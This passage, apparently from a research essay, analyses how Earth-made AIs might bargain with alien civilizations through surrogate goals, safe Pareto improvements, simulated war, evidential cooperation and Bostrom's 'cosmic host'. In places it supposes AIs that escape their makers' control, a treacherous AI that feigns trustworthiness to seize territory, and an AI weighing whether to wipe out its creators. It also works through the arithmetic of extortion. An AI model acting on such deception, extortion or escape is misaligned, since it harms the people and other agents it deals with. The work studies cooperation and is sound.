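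The surrogate must also be separate from what the makers already value. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, Bob could target both the surrogate and her existing goals with one death threat. Even when the goals are separate, A might threaten both at once to frighten B more. Baumann therefore suggests a surrogate with no upper limit. If B's distress grows with every galaxy A burns, A can make a bigger threat by threatening to burn more of its own galaxies, leaving B's alone.

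It is harder to choose a surrogate that takes the right amount of resources to attack. If carrying out the surrogate threat would use up 7 of A's galaxies, A gains only 1.5 on average from making it, so A goes back to the real threat. If it would use up 3, A gains 3.5, and more strangers will find B worth threatening. Baumann wants surrogates to be as close as possible to *threatener-neutral*, meaning that they make threats neither more nor less attractive. This is partly because a threatener who loses out may punish the makers for adopting the surrogate by attacking what they originally cared about. The resources needed also change over time and differ between threateners, so he proposes tying the surrogate to the original goal in a way that makes both easier or harder to attack together.

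The makers usually won't know how much it would cost A to carry out each threat. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (Baumann) lists this as one of the two main obstacles, and *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models the case in which only the threatener knows these costs. In a simple version, the surrogate threat costs A anywhere from 3 to 7 galaxies, with every value equally likely, and the real one costs 5. If B concedes half the time to both, half of all threateners stick with the real threat, and the makers lose 15 galaxies on average. If B concedes to surrogate threats 56% of the time, even a threatener whose surrogate threat costs 7 prefers it to the real one, and the makers' average loss falls to 5.6. But threateners now gain 3.4 galaxies on average instead of 2.75. This may attract strangers who previously didn't think B was worth threatening, and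 the makers would lose another 5.6 galaxies on average to each of them.

Earth may also send out many AIs, each with its own surrogate goal. If they all share the same original values, A might prefer a real threat, which puts pressure on all of them, to a surrogate threat, which puts pressure on only one. Baumann proposes a common scheme that gives agents with similar goals similar surrogates. He thinks this is hard to coordinate among agents that can't communicate, but AIs with a common origin could agree on a scheme before they disperse.

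Baumann also mentions a more ambitious version, in which the event B hates is something its makers would love. For example, B might hate the founding of a flourishing new world, so A would found one to punish B. He calls this version particularly brittle. It gives the makers a reason to want threats carried out, and A would probably notice.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. It's *safe* if this holds whatever strategies the parties started with. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, define this for two parties that each hand their decision to a computer program. Let *p* be the pair of programs, *U<sub>i</sub>*(*p*) the payoff they give party *i*, and *f* a rule that turns each party's program into a new one. Then *f* is a safe Pareto improvement,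 or SPI, if

*U<sub>i</sub>*(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *U<sub>i</sub>*(*p*) for both parties and every *p*,

with a strict gain for some party under some *p*.

Because an SPI has to hold for every *p*, the two sides don't need to agree on what would have happened without it. In Chicken, by contrast, each driver may expect the other to swerve, and then neither will accept a coin toss over who goes first. An SPI also doesn't require a shared idea of fairness. That is a considerable advantage, since two AIs could go to war over the difference between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

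*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) summarizes Oesterheld and Conitzer's original version, in which each party sends a representative without knowing how that representative will play. The parties may jointly restrict their representatives' actions and tell them to value the outcomes differently than the parties do. The theory assumes that representatives never choose an action that is worse than some alternative no matter what the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs.

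The border dispute over 100 galaxies can be adapted to fit. Each side either insists on 59 galaxies or is willing to settle. If both insist, they fight a war, and the outcome is worth 40 galaxies to each. If only one insists, it gets 59 and the other gets 41. If neither does, they split the galaxies evenly. Each side can also choose to come unarmed, but an unarmed side that meets an armed one loses everything, so by default both bring fleets. If both come unarmed and both insist, they can't fight, and their dispute drags on until each ends up with, say, 48.

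The two civilizations could tell their representatives to come unarmed and to treat a drawn-out quarrel as if it were worth only 40 galaxies, the same as a war. The representatives then face the same game as before, so they insist exactly as often as they would have if armed. Whenever there would have been a war, there is now a quarrel, and each civilization gets 48 galaxies instead of 40. Every other outcome stays the same. A surrogate goal works in much the same way, except that only one side changes its values, and the other just has to pick the new target.

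### Renegotiation and simulated war

DiGiovanni and colleagues get a similar result without changing anyone's values. In their setting, each side submits a program that can read the other's code. A *renegotiation program* contains a default program, which is whatever its owner would have submitted anyway, plus a procedure for failed bargaining. It plays its default unless the other side has also submitted a renegotiation program. If both sides have, each program works out what would happen if the two defaults played each other. When the result would be wasteful, each program proposes something better for both, and if the proposals match, they carry it out. Otherwise they play their defaults.

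DiGiovanni gives an example in which A and B bargain over the values of a powerful successor AI. A demands a 50% share no matter what. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but then they struggle for control without using the device. Though still bad, this outcome is much better than the device going off, and neither side had to lower its demand.

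*Simulated conflict* is a special case. Both sides bargain as they otherwise would, but if they can't agree, they simulate the war and honor the result. The winner then gets all 100 galaxies instead of the 80 that a real war would leave. If each side has an even chance of winning the border war, each expects 50 galaxies instead of 40. If A has a three-in-four chance, A expects 75 instead of 60, and B expects 25 instead of 20. DiGiovanni mentions two human precedents: single combat between champions, and counting coup, the Plains Indian custom of winning honor by touching an enemy in battle.

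The loser of a simulated war has to hand over the territory while its real fleet is still intact, so both sides need credible commitments. They also need a simulation that both trust. If they disagree about who would win, they can't simply agree on the odds of a lottery, so they would have to reveal their weapons to the simulator. The side with the more valuable secrets may refuse.

Replacing a real war with a simulated one creates another problem, because both sides then have less reason to avoid disagreement. Suppose A insists on 59 galaxies. If refusing means a real war, which is worth 40 galaxies to B, B accepts the remaining 41. But B would rather refuse if that leads only to a simulated war worth 50. A can make the same calculation, and if both act on it, simulated wars become routine and a side that used to get 59 by insisting no longer does. The definition therefore requires both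 sides to bargain as if failure would still lead to a real war.

DiGiovanni and colleagues deal with part of this problem by limiting how generous the fallback is. Suppose B is always willing to fall back on an even split. Then A loses nothing by insisting on 59, because it gets either 59 or 50. Suppose instead that B's fallback gives A only 41 galaxies, which is what A would have got by giving in. Then A can't do better by forcing a failure than by conceding. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about what the parties believe, each party always does at least as well by being willing to renegotiate this far. Each can then count on getting at least its worst payoff among the outcomes that waste nothing.

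In the border dispute, the guarantee helps very little, since it raises what each side gets when negotiation fails from 40 galaxies to 41. It helps much more if a war would destroy everything, because each side would then get 41 instead of nothing. But the guarantee is 41 only if neither side can demand more than 59. A side can extort more by threatening a worse war, and the guarantee falls as the largest possible demand rises. The result is best understood as protection against catastrophe, and it does little to prevent ordinary losses.

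### Why a party might decline

By definition, an SPI leaves all parties at least as well off if everyone adopts it and nothing else changes, but each party may still worry that something else will change.

The obvious worry is that B's makers will make it bargain harder, since a surrogate goal gives them a strong incentive to do so. Without a surrogate, lowering B's rate of concession from 50% to 40% raises their average loss per threat from 25 galaxies to 28. With one, the same change reduces their loss from 5 to 4 and A's average gain from 2.5 to 1. A surrogate that looked neutral then leaves threateners worse off, so A has reason to reject it.

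If the makers keep whichever AIs gain the most from bargaining, they will gradually end up with tougher bargainers, even if nobody plans it, because toughness no longer harms the makers. This may be the most serious objection to surrogate goals. The scheme requires people to act as if conflict were as harmful as before, even though they know it isn't.

DiGiovanni distinguishes two conditions that a cautious counterpart might impose. Under *participation independence*, an agent demands what it would have demanded if the other side had refused to take part in the SPI. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse. Suppose A demands 60 galaxies whether or not B takes part, but would have demanded only 50 if it had known that B wouldn't. A meets the first condition but fails the second, because the prospect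 of a less harmful failure led it to demand more from the start.

The argument for participation independence is simply that B can't weaken its bargaining position by taking part. DiGiovanni admits that the argument for foreknowledge independence is less clear. Its appeal is that if A adopts an SPI and then meets someone who won't use it, A's demands will be no higher than they would have been without it, so the SPI hasn't made a real war more likely. I would expect a counterpart that has lost out as in the 40% example to want both kinds of independence.

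Both conditions depend on what an agent would have done in circumstances that never arose, and the other side needs some way to check this. In the formal setting, the other side reads the code and works out how the program would have responded. DiGiovanni hopes that surrogate goals might avoid this requirement. If the makers give an AI a surrogate goal and leave every bargaining decision to it, the other side only has to verify the goal, because the AI itself cares about losing and has no reason to be reckless. This works only if the AI adopts the surrogate goal before anyone makes other commitments on its behalf. He quotes Oesterheld's worry about someone who plans to give an AI surrogate goals in 20 years and, because of that plan, makes many decisions differently in the meantime, such as how to train it.

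B might also fear that if it announces it's willing to simulate wars, A will take this as a sign of weakness, refuse to take part and raise its demands. DiGiovanni and colleagues exclude this possibility in their proofs by assuming that nobody punishes willingness to renegotiate. That assumption is reasonable when A can read B's code and see that B treats opponents who opt out exactly as it did before, but less so when A relies on crude signals, such as whether B uses SPIs at all. DiGiovanni lists this as an open problem, along with the fact that one of the algorithms can be exploited because it offers its fallback unconditionally.

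The parties may also want different SPIs. A might propose a simulated war with odds that favor A, while B proposes a coin toss. They would then be in the same kind of dispute they were trying to escape. This dispute is usually less dangerous, but if they can't settle it, they fight the original war.

Oesterheld has raised a more fundamental objection to his own theory. An SPI is better than the strategies it replaces, but not necessarily better than every other strategy. If B's makers can rebuild B to care about burned galaxies, they can also rebuild it to refuse all threats, and they might do better that way. One reply is to have the makers adopt the surrogate first and consider refusal afterwards. Another, which DiGiovanni and colleagues attempt, is to look for SPIs that improve on any set of starting strategies. Together, these replies make a good case for adding a surrogate to some other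 policy, but they don't show that an agent able to commit to anything would choose a neutral surrogate and nothing more.

### How often there is something to agree on

An SPI may not exist even when the parties are willing to use one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study *token games*, in which two sides commit to real-world actions that depend on the result of a game, then play that game with moves that are only words on paper. They look for token games that have the same structure as the real one but better payoffs. In one example, a version of Chicken, the players rescale every payoff *v* to 0.5*v* + 2.5. A crash then gives each player −2 instead of −9, a swerve against a daring opponent is worth 3 instead of 1, and the best outcome is still worth 5. The incentives keep their proportions, so the players have no reason to become more daring.

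This answers the objection that making conflict less harmful makes everyone bargain harder, but it fails in the border dispute. The three peaceful outcomes already use all 100 galaxies, so neither side can gain from any of them without the other losing, and their payoffs have to stay fixed. Rescaling is linear, so if it leaves two different payoffs of a player unchanged, it leaves all of that player's payoffs unchanged, including the 40 for war. Payments between the sides don't help. This problem will tend to arise particularly in disputes over how to divide something.

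Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that the two civilizations sell a contract to a third party before playing the token game. The civilizations commit to split the galaxies peacefully whatever happens in that game, but if both insist, they pay the contract holder 20 galaxies and keep 40 each. In the border game's mixed equilibrium, each side insists 90% of the time, because war is only one galaxy worse than giving in. Both therefore insist 81% of the time, and the contract is worth 16.2 galaxies. If a third party pays that price, each side gets 8.1 galaxies up front, and its average payoff rises from 41.9 to 50. The sale doesn't change the incentives, since both sides receive the payment regardless of how they play. However, the buyer must have no influence on the game, and two civilizations meeting in an otherwise empty region won't find a buyer.

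To see how common SPIs are, the same authors generated random two-player games with three to nine actions per player, 50,000 of each size. The table shows the share of games in which various kinds of commitment made an SPI possible, and who stood to gain.

| Commitments available | Some SPI exists | Only one side can gain | Both want the same SPI | They must bargain over SPIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
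| Delegates told to value outcomes differently | 6.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| The same, with payments | 12.1% | 0% | 4.7% | 7.4% |
| Token games | 9.0% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Token games with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 4.9% | 8.4% |

Payments make SPIs about five times as common in token games, but in most of the games where one exists, only one side can gain, so the other has no particular reason to pursue the SPI, though no reason to object either. Delegates with altered values help in far fewer games, but when they do, the sides almost always want the same SPI.

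Random payoffs are a poor model of a territorial dispute, and the figures for payments assume that the players can transfer any amount without loss. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often two civilizations would find an SPI, but they do suggest that one isn't always available, at least under strict rules that preserve every incentive. Surrogate goals and simulated wars apply more widely because they rely on the parties' commitment to bargain as before.

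### When the other side is a stranger

The literature is mostly about AIs on Earth, which can inspect one another and share a history. Suppose instead that B comes from Earth, has a surrogate goal, and meets an A that has never heard of Earth.

A would first have to recognize the surrogate. It can learn B's ordinary values by watching B settle galaxies, defend them and presumably look after whoever lives there, but a good surrogate almost never affects what B does, so A can't learn it this way. Baumann identifies this tension between credibility and non-interference as the other main obstacle to surrogate goals, and it's worst when the threatener can only observe behavior. B could tell A about the surrogate, and a physical event such as burning a galaxy is easier to describe to an alien than an insult to a flag, but A would have no evidence beyond B's own statement.

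B could also spend resources to convince A that it really holds the surrogate goal. If A accepts the surrogate with probability *v*, the makers lose an average of 25 − 20*v* galaxies per threat. Raising *v* from 30% to 80% saves 10 galaxies for each threat B expects to receive, so the makers could reasonably spend up to that much on conspicuous efforts to prevent the hated event.

Surrogate goals suit first contact better than refusal does in one respect. Refusal backfires if too few strangers know about it, but if nobody believes in the surrogate, *v* is zero and the makers lose 25 galaxies, the same as without it, because B still cares about its original goals and still concedes to real threats half the time. The makers risk little by trying, unless A decides to punish them for it.

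Renegotiation programs are more fragile. They do nothing useful until they identify each other as renegotiation programs, and DiGiovanni and colleagues leave to future work the case where the players can't read each other's code precisely. Civilizations with separate origins would share no programming language. Both might have thought of simulated war, since the idea is simple, but if B's program doesn't recognize A's version, it plays its default and they fight a real war.

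Verifying a surrogate goal is as hard as verifying a policy of refusal. Baumann suggests that advanced AIs might verify each other's goals by running faithful simulations of each other. A might be able to do this if B handed over a complete copy of itself, but A would then also learn everything else about B, including its weaknesses.

Distance gives B one advantage here. If B is 250 million light years from home, its makers can't overrule it during the negotiation, so they have left the bargaining entirely to B. A needs to check only B itself. This is close to the arrangement that DiGiovanni hopes would remove the need to verify what B would have done in other circumstances.

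B's present design doesn't tell A why B is as tough as it is. Perhaps B's makers would have built an AI that concedes half the time, but then thought of surrogate goals and built one that concedes 40% of the time. A could check participation independence by looking at B's present design. To check foreknowledge independence, A would have to know what people on Earth would have built hundreds of millions of years ago if they had never thought of surrogate goals, and B itself may not know that. A can't find out by experiment either. It would have to observe roughly 150 threats to tell a concession rate of 50% from one of 40% with reasonable confidence, and it still wouldn't know the reason for the rate.

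The makers could compensate A for its suspicion by reducing what A loses when it carries out the surrogate threat. If that loss is 2.5 galaxies instead of 5, A still gains 2.5 on average when B concedes 40% of the time, as much as it would have gained from threatening the original, softer B. A then doesn't need to trust anyone's motives. If its suspicion is wrong and B concedes half the time, A gains 3.75 on average. The makers lose no more per threat than before, but they have made extortion more profitable, so they should expect more of it.

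I think surrogate goals are therefore a sensible precaution against strangers, with modest expected benefits. The makers would have to install one before B makes other commitments, and so long before B meets anyone. They would have to guess what civilizations they know nothing about will lose by making threats. A surrogate that scales with the resources the threatener wastes is probably the best guess, because waste is a loss in any economy.

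None of these methods makes either side ask for less. Two civilizations that both insist on 59 galaxies will still fail to agree, though the failure will do less harm. How often bargaining fails depends on how willing the two sides are to compromise.

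## Openness to compromise and respect for others' norms

An AI may settle disputes easily because it wants little, because it has a policy of looking for deals, or because it defers to rules that others already follow. It can have any one of these traits without the others. For example, it might need only a few galaxies but refuse to negotiate over any of them, or want every galaxy but always be willing to negotiate.

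### Values that make compromise cheap

Values are *resource-satiable* if each further unit of resources adds less value than the one before, so that a modest share for certain is better than a gamble on getting everything. Bostrom thinks human values are like this, since people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. An agent with linear values would be indifferent between the two.

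In the border dispute over 100 galaxies, both sides valued galaxies linearly. Suppose instead that B values them by their square root, so that 100 galaxies are worth only ten times as much to it as one. War gives B an even chance of 80 galaxies or nothing, which it values at half the square root of 80, or about 4.47. That is the square root of 20, so B would accept 20 guaranteed galaxies in place of a war, compared with 40 if it valued them linearly. A still needs 40, so it will let B have at most 60. The range of splits that both prefer to war doubles in width, from 20 galaxies to 40.

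Peace gets easier, but B's share shrinks. The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, counts them in each side's own units of value. If B gets *x* galaxies, the product is

(√*x* − √20) × (60 − *x*)

which is largest when *x* is about 38.5. B gets less than half because it has more to fear from a war, and because its last few galaxies add little to its own score while each of them counts in full for A.

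| Who has square-root values | Shares for B that both sides prefer to war | B's share under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 to 60 | 50 |
| Only B | 20 to 60 | 38.5 |
| Both | 20 to 80 | 50 |

B values 38.5 galaxies at 6.2, a war at 4.5 and an even split at 7.1. Accepting 38.5 galaxies instead of an even split gives B 23% fewer galaxies but only 12% less value. That can be a good bargain if tougher agents often end up fighting. Suppose B's makers also value galaxies by the square root of their number, and can send either an AI that bargains as they would or a tougher one that bargains as if every galaxy counted equally. Suppose also that the tougher AI gets 50 galaxies whenever talks succeed, while the softer one always settles for 38.5. The makers should then send the softer AI if the tougher one's talks would end in war more than a third of the time.

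Makers with linear values should never send the softer AI, because it accepts 38.5 galaxies when fighting every time would bring them an average of 40. The right choice therefore depends largely on what people on Earth value, and they disagree. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, imagines a peaceful, law-abiding group of people whose great passion is making paperclips. They acquire most of the galaxies fairly, leave everyone else ample room, and turn the rest into paperclips. Carlsmith would still consider this a catastrophic waste. Anyone who agrees with him has values that a single galaxy would not come close to satisfying.

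Satiable values also make B easier to extort. If A can commit itself to a take-it-or-leave-it demand, it can now ask for 79 galaxies instead of 59, because B prefers the remaining 21 to a war. Demanding 79 is worthwhile if B gives in more than about 26% of the time, while demanding 59 requires B to give in more than about 53% of the time. A may not know which kind of agent it has met. If it thinks at least half of strangers have square-root values, it does better on average by demanding 79 than 59, but that demand leads to war with every stranger whose values are linear. A satiable AI therefore needs a policy on threats even more than one with linear values does.

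The example also leaves out everything else that B owns. In Hanson's model, an expanding civilization ends up with at least 100,000 galaxies. If B values its total holdings at their square root, its values are almost linear over a range of 100 galaxies, and the war is worth 39.996 guaranteed galaxies to B instead of 20. Returns that diminish this gradually matter in a war for survival but hardly at all in a border dispute. B would be relaxed about the border only if its values leveled off, so that beyond some number of galaxies it had practically no use for more. Such an AI could give up all 100 without much regret, though it might still want them as a buffer to protect the galaxies it cares about.

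### Cooperating with agents out of reach

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) gives even an agent with unlimited wants a reason to compromise. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) derives it from Douglas Hofstadter's superrationality, the idea that one should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent because doing so makes it more likely that the opponent cooperates too.

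*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi and Aldred, 2024) presents the simplest case, in which two exact copies of one agent can't communicate and will never meet again. Each can press a button that gives itself $1 or a button that gives the other copy $2. Whatever the other copy does, each gets $1 more by pressing the selfish button, so causal decision theory recommends that one. But the copies reason identically and will press the same button, so either both get $1 or both get $2. Evidential and functional decision theory therefore recommend the generous button.

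The less similar two agents are, the weaker the evidence one's choice gives about the other's. An agent's choice is good evidence of what a copy made yesterday will do, weaker evidence about an identical twin, and weaker still about a random human, alien or AI. ECL makes up for this with the number of reasoners, which is enormous if the universe is vast or infinite. Even if a choice is only very slight evidence about each of them, that evidence can add up to a great deal.

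Chi and Aldred illustrate this with a million agents. Ten thousand of them share your values, and the other 990,000 want things that are worthless to you. Each agent can produce either $1 worth of what it values or $3 worth spread evenly across what all million agents value. Your choice raises the probability that an agent who shares your values chooses the same way by 0.2 percentage points, and that any other agent does by 0.1 points. If you produce only what you value, the expected total is about $21 worth of it, nearly all from like-minded agents who do the same. If you share, the expected total is about $30 worth, nearly all from agents with other values.

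Halving both percentages lowers the totals to about $11 for keeping to your own values and $15 for sharing, so sharing is still better. The result depends on the ratio of the two percentages. In the example, your choice is half as informative about strangers as about like-minded agents. If it were only a third as informative, sharing would bring $20.4 and keeping to your own values $21, and the argument for cooperation would fail. Nobody has measured this ratio for real agents, let alone for aliens.

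The agents you help by cooperating needn't be the ones that help you. Chi and Aldred describe three agents in a ring. The first can keep $1 or give the second $4, the second can keep $1 or give the third $5, and the third can keep $2 or give the first $7. No two of them can trade. If they all reason alike and describe the choice to themselves as keeping or giving, they all give, and they receive $7, $4 and $5. ECL therefore recommends a general policy of helping the values of other agents who reason this way whenever you can do so more efficiently than you can help your own. Chi and Aldred conclude that it may be important to build advanced AI to be cooperative towards other value systems, even if its makers fail to align it with their own. Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* tentatively estimates that, if ECL works with distant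 aliens that evolved, people should care perhaps 1.5 to 10 times as much about benefiting such civilizations as they otherwise would.

The weakest step is the assumption that aliens make this decision in a similar way. Chi and Aldred offer two reasons to expect some convergence. If there is one correct way to reason, capable agents should tend to find it. If there isn't, successful agents should still resemble one another because they reason in ways that work. They acknowledge that others dispute this. Both reasons are also compatible with successful agents converging on causal decision theory and pressing the selfish button.

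Designing an AI around ECL raises a further difficulty. An AI that treats its own choices as evidence in every situation is open to the extortion by good news in the termite case. Functional decision theory avoids that, but leaves it unclear how far an alien's choice depends on B's procedure. ECL also requires an agent to care about places it can never affect. A commenter pointed this out on *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, the LessWrong forum version of the same explainer, and the reply conceded that without such concern ECL would have much less bearing on what to do. According to CLR's *Overview* of the subject, ECL is not currently one of the group's research priorities, although some of the work was done there.

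ECL would give B less guidance at the border than one might expect. If both sides value galaxies linearly, A gains exactly what B loses when B hands one over, so ECL gives B no reason to be generous. But a war destroys 20 galaxies, so ECL counts against any demand that risks war. ECL also supports favors that help A more than they burden B, such as putting one galaxy's worth of effort into something A values as much as three galaxies, provided A also reasons about ECL. B would have to find that out at first contact, when it knows least about A.

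### Earning trust by treating the weak well

Carlsmith reaches a similar disposition through ethics, without assuming a large universe. He wants humans to be the kind of agents that aliens would not fear if they discovered they were about to create us. Such agents give others' preferences some intrinsic weight. They don't kill others or take what belongs to them, and they help others on the recipients' terms when this requires little sacrifice. They need not adopt others' values, and they may still intervene against something like torture.

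Carlsmith also distinguishes defending one's own territory from competing over territory that nobody owns yet. He thinks distant galaxies aren't ours in any meaningful sense, and he compares a dispute over them to two countries racing to settle empty land. On this view, B may compete hard for the 100 galaxies but shouldn't fight for them as if A were invading its home.

Some people hope that this kind of conduct would help B at first contact. B could point to its history, especially its treatment of the humans who made it. They were far weaker than B and could not have punished it, so if they are alive and thriving, A has evidence of how B behaves when nobody can stop it. Carlsmith notes that the practical benefits of tolerance usually arise between parties of roughly comparable power. Humanity would lack such power, so B's kindness to it would be hard to explain as prudence and could therefore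 be informative to A.

How much A can learn from whether B kept its creators alive depends on what untrustworthy AIs do. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critique of Bostrom's draft from March 2026, points out that preserving humanity would take virtually none of a superintelligence's resources on a cosmic scale. This makes it easier to hope that an AI will do it, but it also means that an AI with bad intentions could easily do it too. Suppose half of all expanding AIs are trustworthy, and that 95% of the trustworthy ones and 60% of the others keep their creators alive. If A finds B's creators alive, its confidence that B is trustworthy rises from 50% to only 61%, whereas if it finds that B wiped them out, its confidence drops to 11%.

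To prove more, B would have to give up more for humanity than an impostor would. In the border dispute, an honest B gains 10 galaxies if A trusts it enough to agree on an even split. A treacherous B might persuade A to lower its guard and then seize all 100, which is 60 more than it could expect from an open war. The impostor would therefore give up more for a good reputation than the honest AI would, so a sacrifice alone doesn't show A which one it is facing. But an AI that cares about humans doesn't regard supporting them as a sacrifice. Keeping humans on one planet shows very little, but if B has given them hundreds of galaxies to live in, an impostor would have lost more by doing so than it could win at this border.

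A also has to be able to check whether humans are thriving, which requires some idea of what a thriving human looks like. If Earth is 250 million light-years behind the frontier, A can at best see it as it was 250 million years ago, and B controls any other evidence that reaches the frontier.

*Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* proposes making cooperation explicitly conditional on how a superintelligence treats its creators. Humanity would broadcast what it knows about alignment, along with a commitment that any aligned superintelligence it builds will "defect" against superintelligences that aren't aligned with their own creators' values. The post calls the plan's feasibility questionable. The threat would also make good treatment of creators weaker evidence of alignment, because an AI might spare its creators only out of fear of punishment. And the plan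 would commit Earth to conflict with superintelligences it hasn't met, which is how commitment races go wrong.

It would be rash for an AI to destroy its creators if it thinks alien civilizations might one day ask about them. This gives the AI a small reason to spare humanity, but one far too uncertain to replace alignment.

### The cosmic host and the good cosmic citizen

Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* argues that there is probably a cosmic host, an entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale, and that AI from Earth ought to respect its norms. This goes beyond dealing fairly with individual alien civilizations.

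A host would exist if our world is simulated or if the universe is infinite. Bostrom adds that even a finite universe may be large enough to contain many advanced civilizations, and that some theories of physics imply many other universes. He also includes gods and any superintelligences that humanity later creates.

A host with many members might have no common norms, and Bostrom allows for members that ignore or fight one another. But he sees several ways norms could arise. Advanced societies might converge on similar values as they gain the ability to redesign themselves. It is possible that even AIs that escaped their makers' control would mostly end up wanting the same thing. Members could also develop norms through contact, as human societies do, or coordinate without contact by predicting one another. Even enemies might want the same rule, as two countries at war may both want an arbitrator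 strong enough to make them stop.

Following such norms is prudent because the host may reward those who follow them or penalize those who don't. Bostrom also gives moral reasons. Morality might partly consist of these norms, or of an idealized version of them. Ordinary decency might also require respecting them. He compares this to leaving the window open in a shared sleeping compartment if all the other passengers want it open, or following the rules of the house as a guest. And if there are moral truths, he sees no reason to think that humans, with their peculiar evolution and troubled history, would be better at finding them than the average member of the host.

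Bostrom concludes that people should design any superintelligence to be a *good cosmic citizen* that cooperates broadly, contributes to the common good and avoids pushing its own claims too hard. The norms might let it use some of the resources it controls for its own purposes and give it some say in what the norms should be, though it should not decide how much say it gets. Votes might be allocated by civilization, available energy, seniority or power, and Bostrom thinks it would be wrong to insist on whichever scheme looks fairest to us. A good citizen might help end conflicts among members of the host, though he warns that clumsy meddling could make matters worse. He also suggests that "game theory may be morally suspect" and that the host might object to a newcomer that approaches it as a maximizer. That objection could also apply to most work on AI bargaining, which consists of comparing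 payoffs.

Bostrom also thinks that what a new AI wants plausibly matters less to the host than how cooperative it is, which depends partly on its decision theory and partly on how easily it is satisfied. He suggests that giving a superintelligence a highly satiable goal could be technically easier than aligning it fully with what humans want. If so, developers who expect to fall short of full alignment could at least aim for an AI that other civilizations can accept.

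The suggestion is attractive, but Bostrom doesn't argue for it in any detail. A goal that stops at one galaxy may not limit an AI to one galaxy, since the AI might take another 99 to make its hold on the first slightly more secure. Satiable goals would also give people on Earth some protection, because they make an AI less willing to gamble. An AI that values galaxies linearly would give up one galaxy, guaranteed through cooperation, for any chance above 1% of seizing 100. An AI that values them by their square root would need a chance above 10%. But the host may prefer outcomes that are bad for humanity. Bostrom points out that if AIs that escape alignment all tend to want the same thing, and the host consists mostly of such AIs, it might prefer that humanity fail at alignment too.

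### Climbing the ladder

*What can we say about the cosmic host* breaks Bostrom's argument down into five assumptions, each depending on the ones before it. Advanced aliens and AIs must be rational in some recognizable sense. Some of them must be able to coordinate over vast distances. They must have stable preferences about what happens on a cosmic scale. Some of those preferences must be binding on us, or at least wise for us to follow. Finally, a superintelligence must be able to discover what they are. Moderate doubts about each assumption add up quickly. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. At 60% each, it is about 8%.

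The critique raises doubts about every step. On rationality, it cites the astronomer Charles Lineweaver, who argues that evolution does not tend towards human-like intelligence. Octopuses have dexterous limbs but have not built radio telescopes, perhaps only because they had no need for them. An alien mind could be well adapted to its surroundings without having anything like our notion of a reason.

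Communication delays of thousands or millions of years favor either small polities or very simple rules for coordination. Civilizations that meet may be able to enforce only what they can verify at the border, so one might be unable to enforce a norm about how another treats beings deep inside its own territory.

Many kinds of advanced civilization might have no preferences about the whole cosmos. The critique collects proposals from astrobiology in which such civilizations merge with their surroundings, hide, lie dormant until the universe is cold enough for more efficient computing, or refuse on principle to influence anyone. The usual reply is that one expansionist civilization is enough to fill the sky. This is a reason to think B will meet someone, but it doesn't show that the civilizations B meets belong to a host with shared norms.

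Even if the ladder is sound, its top step gives an AI very little guidance. Bostrom says much more about the attitude newcomers should take than about what the norms require. In each of his everyday examples, people know what the others want or can find out. The passengers have asked for the window to stay open, and the guest can ask about the rules of the house. B has no such information, and the critique questions whether reasoning or simulation alone could establish even that a host exists.

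The critique proposes a minimal set of norms under which agents should keep their picture of the world accurate, give some weight to every being that matters morally, prioritize preventing extreme suffering, seek compromise in proportion to how strongly their choices are linked, and avoid irreversible steps. These are reasonable norms for an AI to follow, but they closely resemble what people who write about such questions on Earth already believe, which is a reason to suspect that they reflect human views rather than universal ones. The critique raises this problem in another context, when it asks whether humans could recognize alien values as valuable if all their standards for judging are human. Avoiding irreversible steps is the least vulnerable of the five to this problem, because it is useful even to an agent that has no idea what the norms are.

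Uncertainty about the host's members also weakens Bostrom's argument that they would know more about morality than we do. If the host consists mostly of AIs that escaped their makers' control, which he considers possible, its members may be brilliant at physics but care only about a goal as arbitrary as making paperclips. Their agreement on a rule would then reflect their interests and give us no evidence that the rule is right.

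### When deference invites exploitation

The critique defines a norm as a standard that several agents understand, expect one another to follow, and uphold by mutual restraint or enforcement. It counts a rule as domination if the only thing upholding it is a powerful civilization's ability to enforce it with almost no effort. B may be wise to obey such a rule, but Bostrom's moral reasons for respecting norms are weak in that case.

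A could exploit B if B defers to others' norms. Suppose A announces that, by long-standing custom, the older civilization takes 59 galaxies out of every 100. If B refuses threats but respects norms, A can get around the refusal by presenting the same demand as a custom. Once strangers learn that B gives way to alleged customs, more of them will invent them. A civilization known to concede to threats invites more threats in the same way, but claiming a custom doesn't even require A to arm itself.

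B could ask for evidence that a rule is more than a demand. A rule that has disadvantaged A in the past is more credible than one that happens to favor it now. B could also ask whether A would accept the same rule with the roles reversed, and whether anyone besides A upholds it. At a first meeting, B would have nobody else to ask. Later, B might have neighbors on opposite sides of its territory that have never been in contact, and if they separately described the same rule, that would be strong evidence of a real norm. But this evidence would come only after several meetings, perhaps hundreds of millions of years too late for the first.

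A more workable form of humility would limit how much B risks on norms it can't confirm. The critique suggests giving cosmic norms a small weight in an AI's decisions at first, and increasing it as evidence accumulates that they exist and shows what they require. Bostrom mentions keeping resources in reserve until humanity either hears from the host or comes closer to matching its knowledge. B could combine the two by leaving, say, 5% of its galaxies untouched. If there turns out to be no host, B can still use them, and will have lost only what it could have gained by using them sooner. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* reports tests in which nearly every current model except Google's Gemini put the host's interests last, so getting an AI to give the host even this much weight may take some effort.

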